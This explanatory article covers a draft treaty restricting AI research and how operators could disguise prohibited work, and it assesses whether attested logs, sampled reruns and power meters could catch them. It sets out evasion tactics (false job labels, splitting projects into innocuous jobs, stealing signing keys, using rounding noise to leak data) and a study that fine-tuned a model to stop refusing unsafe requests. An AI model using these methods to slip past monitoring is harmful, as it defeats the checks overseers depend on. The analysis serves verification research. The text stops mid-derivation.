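# Disguising prohibited AI research as permitted work, and whether activity logs can reveal it

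## What research would be prohibited, and how would logs check it?

Artificial intelligence research and development (AI R&D) is the work of building AI systems and finding better ways to build them. Most of it today is in machine learning, in which a program learns from data instead of following rules that a person writes. A developer chooses a model's design, gathers data, and runs a long computation called training, which adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Shorter rounds of training, called fine-tuning, then fit the model to a particular task. Researchers test the result, change something in the method, and start over. The computation runs on specialized chips in data centers. A job is a unit of computation that someone submits there, such as a training run, an evaluation, or a session in which an AI agent works on its own. A project is the set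 of jobs that serve one research aim.

AI systems now do much of the work of AI research. They write code, launch experiments and analyze the results, so each generation of models can help to produce the next. This is the main reason some people want to restrict AI research. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, says that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, that nobody can predict how much this would speed up progress, and that progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a much starker warning. It says that AIs doing AI research might produce substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years, and that superintelligence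 (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks) could lead to human extinction if it came too early.

### The fullest draft rule

Scher and his coauthors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit in California, have written the fullest draft of an agreement that would restrict AI research. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use for training, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

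A cap on computation alone would not work for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given capability to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations today would fit under a fixed cap of 10²⁴ in three years. A single invention can have a larger effect. By the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind current language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Approaches outside machine learning might need little computation to begin with. The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. Its drafters say that restricting research is normally a bad idea and defend it here only as necessary. They also concede that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities, that inspections might leak sensitive information, and that a government could abuse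 the power to monitor training runs and track researchers.

Article VIII of the draft defines the prohibited research. Two versions are public, and their differences would matter to an inspector. The version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists five categories. The paper's version lists four and puts the remaining one in the text that introduces the list.

| Area | *Article VIII* (website) | Scher and colleagues (paper) |
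|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Better methods for creating frontier models, if they raise capability or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use | Better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly raise capability toward superintelligence or drastically cut the computation needed |
| Dispersed training | Training spread over many sites, or suited to consumer hardware | Training spread over many sites that would allow superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or methods designed to get around the caps |
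| Other paradigms | AI research beyond machine learning | No separate entry; the text that introduces the list covers it |
| Chip manufacture | Advances in making AI chips or their components | The same |
| Chip design | Faster or more efficient AI chips | The same |

Under the website's wording, a new training method that only made a frontier chatbot cheaper to run would be restricted, but the paper's wording would allow it. The paper also welcomes research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or robots for specific tasks, as long as it does not advance general abilities. Industry would find the paper's version easier to accept, but it is harder to enforce because it depends on the size of an effect that researchers may not know until the experiment is over.

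Restricted research comes in two grades. Controlled research may go ahead if the state monitors it and opens it to the Research Controls division, an office of the agreement's technical body. Prohibited research, which the website text calls "banned", may not take place, and no party may fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. Neither version settles which research falls into which grade. The division would decide that, and it could later move the boundary or redefine the categories. Inspectors would be checking logs against a rule that changes, so a log that recorded only the category a job was approved under would soon lose its value.

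The drafters would check all this mostly by keeping track of people. The website version of *Article IX* proposes interviewing researchers who have worked on restricted topics or now work near them, monitoring their employment and whereabouts, and placing resident auditors in high-risk organizations, including projects that are hard to tell apart from restricted research. The paper's list is much the same but leaves out monitoring whereabouts. The approach is plausible because few people have the skills. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000 and report a common belief that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development.

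Activity logs appear on neither list. They come in under Article VII, on the use of chips. Operators would declare the workloads they run, and officials could rerun a declared workload to check whether the declaration was accurate. Article VII mainly serves the caps on training. Scher has since compiled a catalog of verification mechanisms (2026), but the draft contains little on research that needs no large training run. Its drafters wrote that verifying that nobody is creating a new AI is much easier than verifying that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as research toward superintelligence. They could leave the harder task for later because, as of August 2025, existing AIs did not clearly seem capable of advancing that research much.

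That assumption is less sound than it once was. Where agents do the research, part of the prohibited work consists of sessions with a finished model, which look from outside like any other use of it. A log meant to reveal prohibited research would have to cover those sessions too.

### Where negotiations stand

No treaty that restricts AI research is in force. In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It did not ask for a ban. Its signatories, who include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, think the world lacks these tools. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has published its own proposal on pacing.

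In September 2026 the United States and China held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month they announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue because President Trump dislikes the word AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Under the plan, each side would learn how the other tests models before release and warn the other of serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan includes no commitment to slow AI development. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would count as an incident, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China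 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi Jinping last met in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump told NBC that both leaders favored at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not gone into what "minimum" means. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also quotes him, on the same day, as opposing strong regulation that would suppress the technology. The two are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Public accounts of these meetings don't mention limits on research, so using logs to enforce such limits is still at the stage of proposals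 and prototypes.

### How an attested log works

Any agreement of this kind has a prover, which must show that it complies, and a verifier, which checks. The prover owns the data center and could easily edit its files. An attested log is a record of data-center activity that guards against this by letting the verifier check where the record came from and detect any later changes.

The log contains one entry per job. When a job starts, software in the data center records a serial number, the time, the account that submitted the job, the chips it occupies, and its label, which is the purpose or category the operator declares. The entry also identifies the program, data and model weights that went in and, later, whatever came out. It can identify these files without disclosing them by recording a hash of each one, which is a short string computed from a file of any length. Changing one character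 in the file produces a very different string, and nobody has a practical way to find two files with the same string. If a dispute arises, the operator hands over the file, and the verifier hashes it and checks whether the result matches the string in the log.

The next step ties the entries together. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it, which makes the log a hash chain:

*h*ᵢ = H(*r*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

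Here *r*ᵢ is the content of entry number *i*, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the previous entry, and H is the hash function. Suppose entry 41 records 400 chips for a job and the operator later changes the figure to 40. The altered entry has a new hash, but entry 42 still contains the old one. To remove the mismatch, the operator must rewrite entry 42, which changes its hash and breaks the link to entry 43, and so on to the end of the log. If the verifier received a copy of the latest hash last week, they can detect even a complete rewrite, because the new chain has a different hash at that point. A digital signature on each entry also shows which machine or program wrote it.

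Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, built such a system for the actions of AI agents. Each entry has 18 fields, including who acted, under what permission, on which input, and with what effect. They prove that if a log passes their checks even though the system broke one of its guarantees, whoever produced the log must have forged a signature, found two inputs with the same hash, or exploited a failure in how the system was deployed. The overhead was small: about 2.7 milliseconds on a minimal task, 4.4 percent on a batch of concurrent tasks, and about 1.1 kilobytes of compressed data for a standard run of eight events. These figures come from a preliminary prototype on a single machine, by two authors at the company AlphaBitCore, and they concern agents, not whole data centers. They suggest that writing the log probably takes little time or storage. They are less relevant to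 an inspector, because the proof assumes that the key used to sign the entries stays safe, and the owner of a data center under inspection has a motive to steal that key and controls the building.

A hash chain also protects only the entries it contains. An operator could leave a job out, or run a doctored logging program that writes false entries from the start.

To prevent omissions from the log, Rhodes and Kang give a single component the credentials for making any lasting change, and require the system to seal the log entry before the change takes effect. The equivalent in a data center would be a scheduler that every chip needs in order to start work. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that cryptography cannot guarantee that the log is complete. Completeness remains an assumption about how well people run the system, with its own probability of failure. Article VII of the draft agreement offers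 an outside check by letting inspectors also measure a facility's power draw, since a large job missing from the log would still use electricity.

Hardware attestation guards against a doctored program. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a processor. When the machine loads a program, the processor computes the program's hash and signs it with that key. The verifier confirms, with the manufacturer's help, that the signature comes from a genuine chip, and compares the hash with the hash of a program both sides have examined. If the hashes match, the agreed logging software was running. The same procedure can show which program a given job ran.

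It is doubtful how well this would work against a state that has physical possession of the chips. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that remote attestation was at an early stage and that current technology likely had security flaws that could let chip owners evade the monitoring. Until it matures, they propose keeping inspectors on site continuously or switching the chips off.

Logs cover only the data centers that keep them, so they contain no record of work done on hidden chips, on clusters below the 16-chip limit or on a whiteboard. To detect such work, the draft agreement relies on intelligence services, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which a state must open a suspected site within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year, and each one would need the consensus of a council whose first members are the United States and China, so either of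 the two could block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues expect that determined intelligence services would notice a large secret effort, but are less sure about one that needs only a few researchers and common hardware. Even at a data center that both sides know about, where every job is logged and nobody has tampered with the entries, prohibited research could still be disguised as permitted work.

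### True entries and false labels

A machine measures most of what is in a log entry, such as the time, the chips, and the hashes, but the operator supplies the label. Signatures and hash chains establish who declared the purpose of a job, when they declared it, and that nobody has altered the declaration since, but not whether it was true. Hardware attestation cannot establish that either. It identifies the software, and as Rhodes and Kang point out, software whose integrity the hardware has confirmed can still carry out a series of actions that nobody authorized. They propose comparing each action with a contract that lists what the agent may do, but an action within those permissions passes regardless of what the person behind it hopes to learn.

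One way to exploit this is relabeling, which means declaring prohibited work under a permitted category. Suppose a laboratory has an idea for a training method that would make general-purpose models far more capable. It tries the method on a mid-sized model and declares the run as lawful fine-tuning for a customer-service product. The stated purpose is false, but the rest of the log entry is authentic, including its hashes. An inspector who reran the job from the logged program and data would therefore reproduce the result and confirm that the computation took place as recorded.

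Decomposition means splitting a project into jobs that each look permitted. The same laboratory might submit its research as a data-cleaning job, several small training runs and a batch of evaluations, all accurately labeled. Each of these jobs is routine in product work. Somebody would have to look at the results together to see that they compare the new training method with the old one.

Relabeling puts a false statement in the log, which an inspector can check by comparing the job with its label. Decomposition may leave no false statement, because each label can accurately describe its job. The evidence is then in how the jobs relate to one another, which a job-by-job review doesn't examine.

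The draft agreement addresses one form of splitting. Scher and colleagues worded the ban on assisting prohibited research broadly so that each state would be responsible for its own share when, for example, a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. This establishes who is responsible once the parts are discovered, but it doesn't help an inspector who has only one country's log recognize that the logged work is part of a prohibited project.

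## Why can the same job belong to permitted or prohibited research?

Researchers can split a project into jobs that look permitted because research on AI methods has few steps that are unique to it. A laboratory looking for a better training method runs much the same programs, on the same chips, as a company preparing a product or testing whether a model is dangerous. They differ in what they hope to learn and what they do with the results.

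### The steps of a research project

The laboratory's idea for a better training method may come from a conversation, or from a session in which an AI agent reads earlier results and proposes a change. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its own models, divides the making of a frontier model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next). It reports that in 2026 the company's models could already match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but were much weaker at choosing goals. An inspector would learn the most from the choice of goal, but making that choice takes the least computation. At most, a log would contain an agent session similar to those that product engineers hold all day.

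Next, the laboratory runs small experiments. It trains a small model with the new method, or fine-tunes an existing one, and adjusts the settings until training runs smoothly. A company that adapts a model to a customer's documents also does trial runs, because settings that suit one model and dataset often fail on another.

The laboratory then needs a comparison, so it trains a second model the old way. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure called compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs *C* operations to reach a certain performance and the new one needs only *C*/*f*(*C*), the gain is *f*(*C*). A gain of 2 at 10²⁰ operations means that the new method needs only 5 × 10¹⁹. To find out which part of a method matters, researchers run ablations, in which they change one component at a time and keep the rest the same. Product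 teams make the same comparisons to cut costs. Gundlach and his colleagues ran theirs to explain where past progress had come from, but their jobs would be hard to tell from those of a laboratory designing a new kind of network.

If the method passes earlier tests, the laboratory tries it on a larger model. This step is the most visible because it uses more chips for longer, but a company also trains larger models when it prepares the next version of its product. Anthropic describes most progress in AI as a cycle of scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which is also a fair description of product development.

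The last step is evaluation, which every developer does, and some evaluations include the whole research cycle on a small scale. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and starts again. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speedup of 4 times. Regulators would want to know these results, but the test also produces faster training code. If a speedup carried over to large models, it could fall under the draft agreement's restrictions on more efficient training.

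### How small the pieces can be

The early steps can take very little computation. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) cataloged 36 inventions used in pretraining, the long first phase of training, for two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated how much computation the original paper's experiments took and how powerful the hardware was. About half of the inventions would have been possible on eight H100 chips or fewer. A cap on total operations, set at the amount used to train the 2019 language model GPT-2, would also have allowed about half. Nine took a negligible number of operations. These were often faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, which don't need a full training run to confirm, though some needed a lot of hardware for a short time.

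All the experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips that are now outdated. Eight H100s at full speed could finish them in under an hour and a half. To need approval under the draft agreement, a training run would have to use 250 times as many operations as all of these experiments combined. A monitored cluster would still log such an experiment, among many other small jobs that didn't need approval.

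Barnett, who works at the same institute as the agreement's drafters, gives several reasons his figures could mislead. He counted only published experiments, so failed attempts and later tests at larger scale are missing, as is everything done after pretraining. But the inventors were not short of chips and could probably have managed with fewer. Among inventions that used a significant amount of computation, the amount also grew about 2.5 times a year. If that continued until 2028, the typical one would take 10²⁴ operations and the typical hardware would equal about 1,000 H100s, which would make the work much easier to notice.

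Gundlach and colleagues measured how much computation inventions save. They trained small transformers and small LSTMs, an older type of network that takes in text one piece at a time, with between 1.6 million and 29 million weights. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the amounts of computation used in 2023, the advantage of an early transformer is 352 times. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data adds another factor of 3.7, while all the inventions whose benefit does not depend on scale together add a factor of only 2.6. The transformer and the better balance make up 88 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The exact multipliers are uncertain because they come from tiny models and are sensitive to the slope of a fitted line, but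 these two changes still made up most of the gain when the researchers varied the difference in slopes by 25 percent either way. A single figure for what an invention saves, like the factor of 7.2 that Scher and colleagues cite for the transformer, therefore means little unless the scale is also given.

Gundlach and his coauthors conclude that an important invention may look modest in small experiments. It could even make small models worse, in which case researchers would have to spend heavily before they recognized its importance.

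These findings are compatible with Barnett's because he counted inventions, whereas Gundlach and colleagues weighed them by effect. The transformer fits both findings, since it took little computation to invent but most of its value appeared only in much larger models. A laboratory could therefore search for ideas in jobs too small to attract attention, but confirming the ideas that matter most would probably take a job large enough to attract it. Scher (2026) argues similarly in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* and proposes that inspectors check the code of training runs on monitored clusters for new methods.

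How long this would hold is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past inventions helped more at large scale, but suggests that developers may have found such methods because they were scaling up. Under a cap, developers would have reason to look for methods that work well in small models, as Barnett also expects, and those methods might never need a large run.

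### When a safety test trains the model

Safety evaluation is a hard case because an agreement meant to make AI safer can hardly forbid it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for more reliable ways to elicit harmful capabilities, which means getting a model to show the most dangerous things it can do, rather than what it does by default. Training the model is one thorough way to do this.

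OpenAI did so in 2025 before it released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. Teaching such a model to refuse dangerous requests gives limited protection, since anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore considered a skilled team of attackers that could spend millions of dollars on computation but could not build a comparable model from scratch. As such a team might, they fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and cybersecurity.

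The researchers mostly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens behavior that earns a high score. One stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none. For biology, the model trained on specialist questions and learned to use a web browser better. For cybersecurity, it practiced on 264 competition exercises. They used the same training software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

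The model improved substantially on many biology tests, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had become more capable. It still scored below o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on all but one of the company's internal biology tests. The cybersecurity training made little difference. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model did not reach OpenAI's "High" level of danger. This result contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the original model, though it did not release the modified versions.

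This work used capability training to run a safety test. The training data, particularly the part that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, would give an inspector some hints, but not enough to determine whether the work was permitted or prohibited. Wallace and colleagues note that fine-tuning for harmless abilities, such as general science, can also produce dangerous ones.

The overlap between permitted and prohibited research grows as testers become more thorough. Most of the model's failures in the cybersecurity exercises had little to do with cybersecurity. It managed its time badly, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. For a more demanding test, the testers would have to train these weaknesses away, which would produce a better general-purpose agent. The researchers also say they may have underestimated the worst case because they could have used more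 varied training data, better software around the model, or additional pretraining, all of which a company would also try if it simply wanted a better model.

OpenAI's safety framework covers a third danger, self-improvement, which the team left out. They judged that gpt-oss was not close to a high level of that ability and that a modest amount of fine-tuning was unlikely to change this. The omission would be harder to defend now that AI systems do a growing share of AI research. But a worst-case test for self-improvement would train a model to be as good as possible at AI research. An agreement might even require such tests. Scher suggests preventing the development of models that could automate prohibited research, and expects evaluations of this ability to include fine-tuning. The test would then create the kind of model that the agreement was meant to prevent, and that model would exist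 for as long as someone kept the weights.

Other safety research has the same difficulty. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which AI agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Although the project studied oversight, its score rose when the strong model got better at its task. Zero meant that the strong model did only as well as the weak one, and 100 percent meant that it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in roughly a week. The agents reached 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computation, but their solution did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

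### How far safety benchmarks track capability

If safety research had its own benchmarks, an inspector could at least infer from a laboratory's tests what kind of progress it was pursuing. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated how distinct safety benchmarks are from capability benchmarks in *Safetywashing*, whose title means presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score. They collected the models' results on 12 benchmarks, which are standard tests of abilities such as reasoning and mathematics, and put them on a common scale. Then they applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. This combination captured about 71 percent of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well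 the rankings agreed, from 100 percent for identical rankings through 0 for no relationship to −100 percent for opposite rankings. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average. In the selection below, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it is used to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Oversight of stronger models, through questions on long texts | 88.8% |
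| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −49.9% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

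Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to general capability. A laboratory that runs one of these on a new model learns roughly what it would learn from a capability test. Ren and colleagues considered WMDP much less open to abuse, because a developer can't raise a model's safety score on it by making the model more capable. WMDP still concerns an inspector, because anyone can use it as a capability test by looking at the raw accuracy instead of the safety score, which counts correct answers against the model.

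The meaning of a measurement can also depend on what researchers compare. The Brier score combines how accurate a model is with how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. When researchers try several techniques on one model, the score may isolate how well confidence matches accuracy, which matters for safety. Across different chat models, however, Ren and colleagues found that the score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy. An inspector who saw only one evaluation would not know which comparison the laboratory intended.

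Later studies support only part of this. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly, sometimes negatively, with scores on capability tests than with one another. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, and of whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones, did measure something separate. They also found that how a test is scored can matter more than its subject, so some of the correlations may come from the scoring format.

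*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined benchmarks for AI agents, including one that tests whether a model can recognize unsafe behavior in records of what agents did. Balanced accuracy on this benchmark, which counts safe and unsafe records equally, had a 71 percent correlation with scores on a common test of knowledge. The share of safe records that a model correctly cleared had only a 16 percent correlation with those scores. That second figure was 85 percent for the first nine models and fell as the researchers added more, which is a reason for caution about any correlation from a few dozen models, including those in *Safetywashing*. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that eight safety benchmarks measured three distinct traits rather than a single trait called "safety". The label "safety evaluation" is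 therefore too broad to help an inspector much, who would need at least the name of the benchmark and how the laboratory scored it.

These correlations come from comparing finished models, which differ in many ways, so none of them shows that a particular safety technique makes a model more capable.

### One job, two readings

Suppose a company takes an open model with 9 billion weights and fine-tunes it to decide insurance claims. The data consist of 60,000 past claims with the correct decisions, each about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) long, and the program goes through them three times. One setting in the code is unusual: it gives less weight to claims that the model already decides correctly. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight and token, the job takes

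6 × (9 × 10⁹) × (3.6 × 10⁸) ≈ 2 × 10¹⁹ operations,

about half as much as the original transformer experiments. The company then evaluates the model on 2,000 claims that it had set aside, and on general tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning. Accuracy on claims rises from 81 to 86 percent, and the general reasoning score from 62 to 65.

If the job is product work, every part of it has an obvious reason. The company wants better decisions on claims, and the unusual setting avoids wasting computation on easy cases. It runs the general tests because fine-tuning a model for one task can damage its other abilities, and a careful developer checks for that before a release.

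Now suppose the company is looking for a better way to train general-purpose models. It is testing the weighting rule, and it uses insurance claims only because they are a convenient supply of problems with known answers. It cares about the three-point gain in reasoning, not the 86 percent, because the gain suggests that the rule improves abilities outside the training data. The program, data, chips and output are the same in both cases. An inspector who treated the general tests as a sign of prohibited research would flag every company that uses them to check its products for side effects.

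The facts that could settle whether the job is permitted lie outside the job itself. An inspector might first check whether the company sells an insurance product that runs on these weights. Scher proposes comparing a developer's records with evidence that others can verify, such as product releases. A match would support the label, but it wouldn't rule out a second purpose, since the company could sell the model and also pursue the weighting rule. The lack of a match would be even weaker evidence, because developers throw away most of their trial models.

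The history of the weighting rule would probably be more informative. There is little left to discover about a rule that has been in textbooks for years, but the company has more to explain if the rule is new and isn't specific to insurance. Only a reviewer who knows the field could judge this, and for unpublished methods they would also have to know what other laboratories are doing.

Records of what people intended and did are the most direct evidence. Scher suggests that organizations register research plans in advance. A later violation would then mean that either the authorities had misclassified the plan or someone had deliberately evaded the process. He concedes that the effects of research are hard to predict. Meeting notes and messages could show whether anyone cared about the reasoning score. A matching run without the new rule could also show this, if an inspector managed to link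 the two jobs.

Even complete records might not settle whether the research was permitted. Under the paper version of the draft agreement, that depends on how large the method's effect is, which is hard to judge from a three-point gain in a model of this size. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the company itself might not know until it tried the rule on a much larger model.

Researchers can also find a new use for a result after the job has ended. *Many Benefits of AGI Could Still Be Realized In A Pause* (2026) proposes a pause that would ban work toward self-improving AI but allow specialist systems in other fields. The insurance job would be permitted under that rule, and rightly so if the engineers who ran it were thinking only about claims. But a month later, one of them might notice the gain in reasoning and start a project to find out why. The company's label was true when it was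 declared, but the job would now be the first experiment in a prohibited project. The agreement would have to specify whether the breach began with that job or with the decision to follow it up.

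## Can technical checks on a single job show that its label is false?

It was hard to establish what the insurance job was for because both versions of the story involved the same computation. But a log entry usually contains other statements, and machines can check many of them. For example, an operator who declares that a job fine-tuned a model with 9 billion weights on 60,000 insurance claims has also stated what program ran, on what data, and roughly how much computation it took.

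*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verification of an AI agreement into four goals, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) adopts this division. One goal is to find secret data centers, which logs can't help with. The other three concern data centers that both sides know about. They are to check whether the computation declared in the log ran as described, whether anything undeclared ran alongside it, and whether the declared computation is allowed. The second paper presents a design for a device that would gather evidence on whether the declared work ran and whether anything else did, but it leaves open how to decide whether the work is allowed.

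An operator who relabels a job may misdescribe its computation or only its purpose. Technical checks have a good chance of exposing an operator who declares a training run as customer service, because that misdescribes the computation. An operator who declares the same run as fine-tuning for an insurance product may have misdescribed only its purpose.

### Rerunning a sample of the declared work

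The most direct way to check a declared job is to run it again. But rerunning everything would take as much computation as the original work, and no company would hand its code, data and weights to a rival state. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a procedure that avoids both problems.

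The prover first commits to a record, before anyone knows which parts the verifier will check. Network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable, sit on the links between a group of chips and the outside world. They hash the data passing in either direction and send the verifier only the hashes. The prover keeps the data and writes a manifest stating which job each stretch of traffic belongs to. A passive splitter in the optical fiber also gives the prover a copy of everything the taps send, so it can confirm that no business secrets leave with the hashes.

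Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover must bring the data behind them, and the settings needed to repeat the job, to a sealed facility inside the data center. The prover, the verifier and a third party each have their own computers there, so neither side has to trust its rival's chips. The computers check the data against the hashes, rerun the computation and compare the result with the recorded traffic. A verdict leaves the facility only if the computers agree, and it reveals little more than which hashes passed or failed.

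Sampling keeps the cost low. If a share *p* of the records is false, a randomly chosen record is sound with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* such records are all sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one false record is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose one record in a thousand is false and the verifier checks 3,200. The chance that every check comes back clean is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4 percent, which leaves a 96 percent chance of catching something. As Cankaya and colleagues note, this doesn't depend on how many records there are in total. The working draft gives these figures for other sample sizes:

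| Records checked | Chance of a catch if 1% are false | Chance of a catch if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 99.995% |

Random checks work best when many jobs have false records, but a research project may consist of only a few dozen jobs in a very large log. If 40 jobs out of 100,000 have false records, 3,000 checks have about a 70 percent chance of catching at least one, and 7,500 checks have about a 95 percent chance. If only one job has a false record, 3,000 checks have a 3 percent chance of catching it. Cankaya argues that moderate odds can still deter a state that wants to keep its cheating secret, since a single catch exposes it. How much they deter depends on what the state stands to lose.

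The formula also assumes that the verifier recognizes every false record it samples. If it recognizes only a share *q* of them, the chance of catching at least one becomes 1 − (1 − *pq*)ⁿ. When the records misstate only a job's purpose, *q* is zero, so the chance is zero however many records the verifier samples.

A failed rerun doesn't prove cheating. AI chips round their results at every step, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, so an honest rerun can come out slightly different. To reproduce a result exactly, the facility needs to know the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, how the job was spread over the chips, and how many requests they processed together at each step. According to Cankaya, only the last of these changes while a model is in use, so the extra record-keeping is modest. The records also matter for security, because without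 them the verifier would have to tolerate small differences, and an operator could use those differences to carry hidden information out of the building. In Cankaya and colleagues' worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak up to 40 megabits a second this way.

If a rerun still doesn't match, the prover may have declared false settings, the equipment may have failed, or the job may not have been what the prover claimed. Cankaya warns that an agreement would collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a violation, and that deterrence would weaken if the prover could pass off every violation as a fault. The draft leaves negotiators to decide how to tell faults from violations.

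Nobody has built the whole system yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their tap to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, but they have not tested one. Their design is for data centers that serve finished models to customers. Large training runs are harder to cover, because the taps would have to enclose the whole cluster or read the much faster links between its chips. A small experiment would probably fit inside one tapped group of a few hundred chips, so its code, data and results would still pass through a tap.

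Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the sealed facility unnecessary. These let the prover show mathematically that a computation gave the stated result, without revealing the private inputs. In one demonstration that Cankaya cites, proving a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights took 803 seconds on one chip, thousands of times longer than the pass itself.

Inspectors can also re-examine committed records later. If the Research Controls division redefined a category, inspectors could check the previous year's records against the new definition. An operator who falsified a record would risk detection by better analysis in the future as well as by the checks in use at the time.

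### How much undeclared work could a power meter miss?

Rerunning declared jobs reveals nothing about jobs that are missing from the log. A meter on the power supply might, since every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a meter would leave possible. They divide the energy *E* that a chip uses into three parts:

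*E* = *aD* + *bH* + *O*

*D* and *H* are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, *a* and *b* are the average energy used by each declared and each hidden operation, and *O* is all other energy use, such as cooling and idle power. The verifier reads *E* from the meter and takes *D* from the declaration. But the energy per operation depends on the values being multiplied, the number format and the voltage. The operator controls all of these, so the verifier knows *a*, *b* and *O* only within a range.

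A reading is suspicious only if it is higher than honest work could explain, that is, higher than *a*ₘₐₓ*D* + *O*ₘₐₓ. Combining this limit with the equation gives the most hidden work that the energy reading allows:

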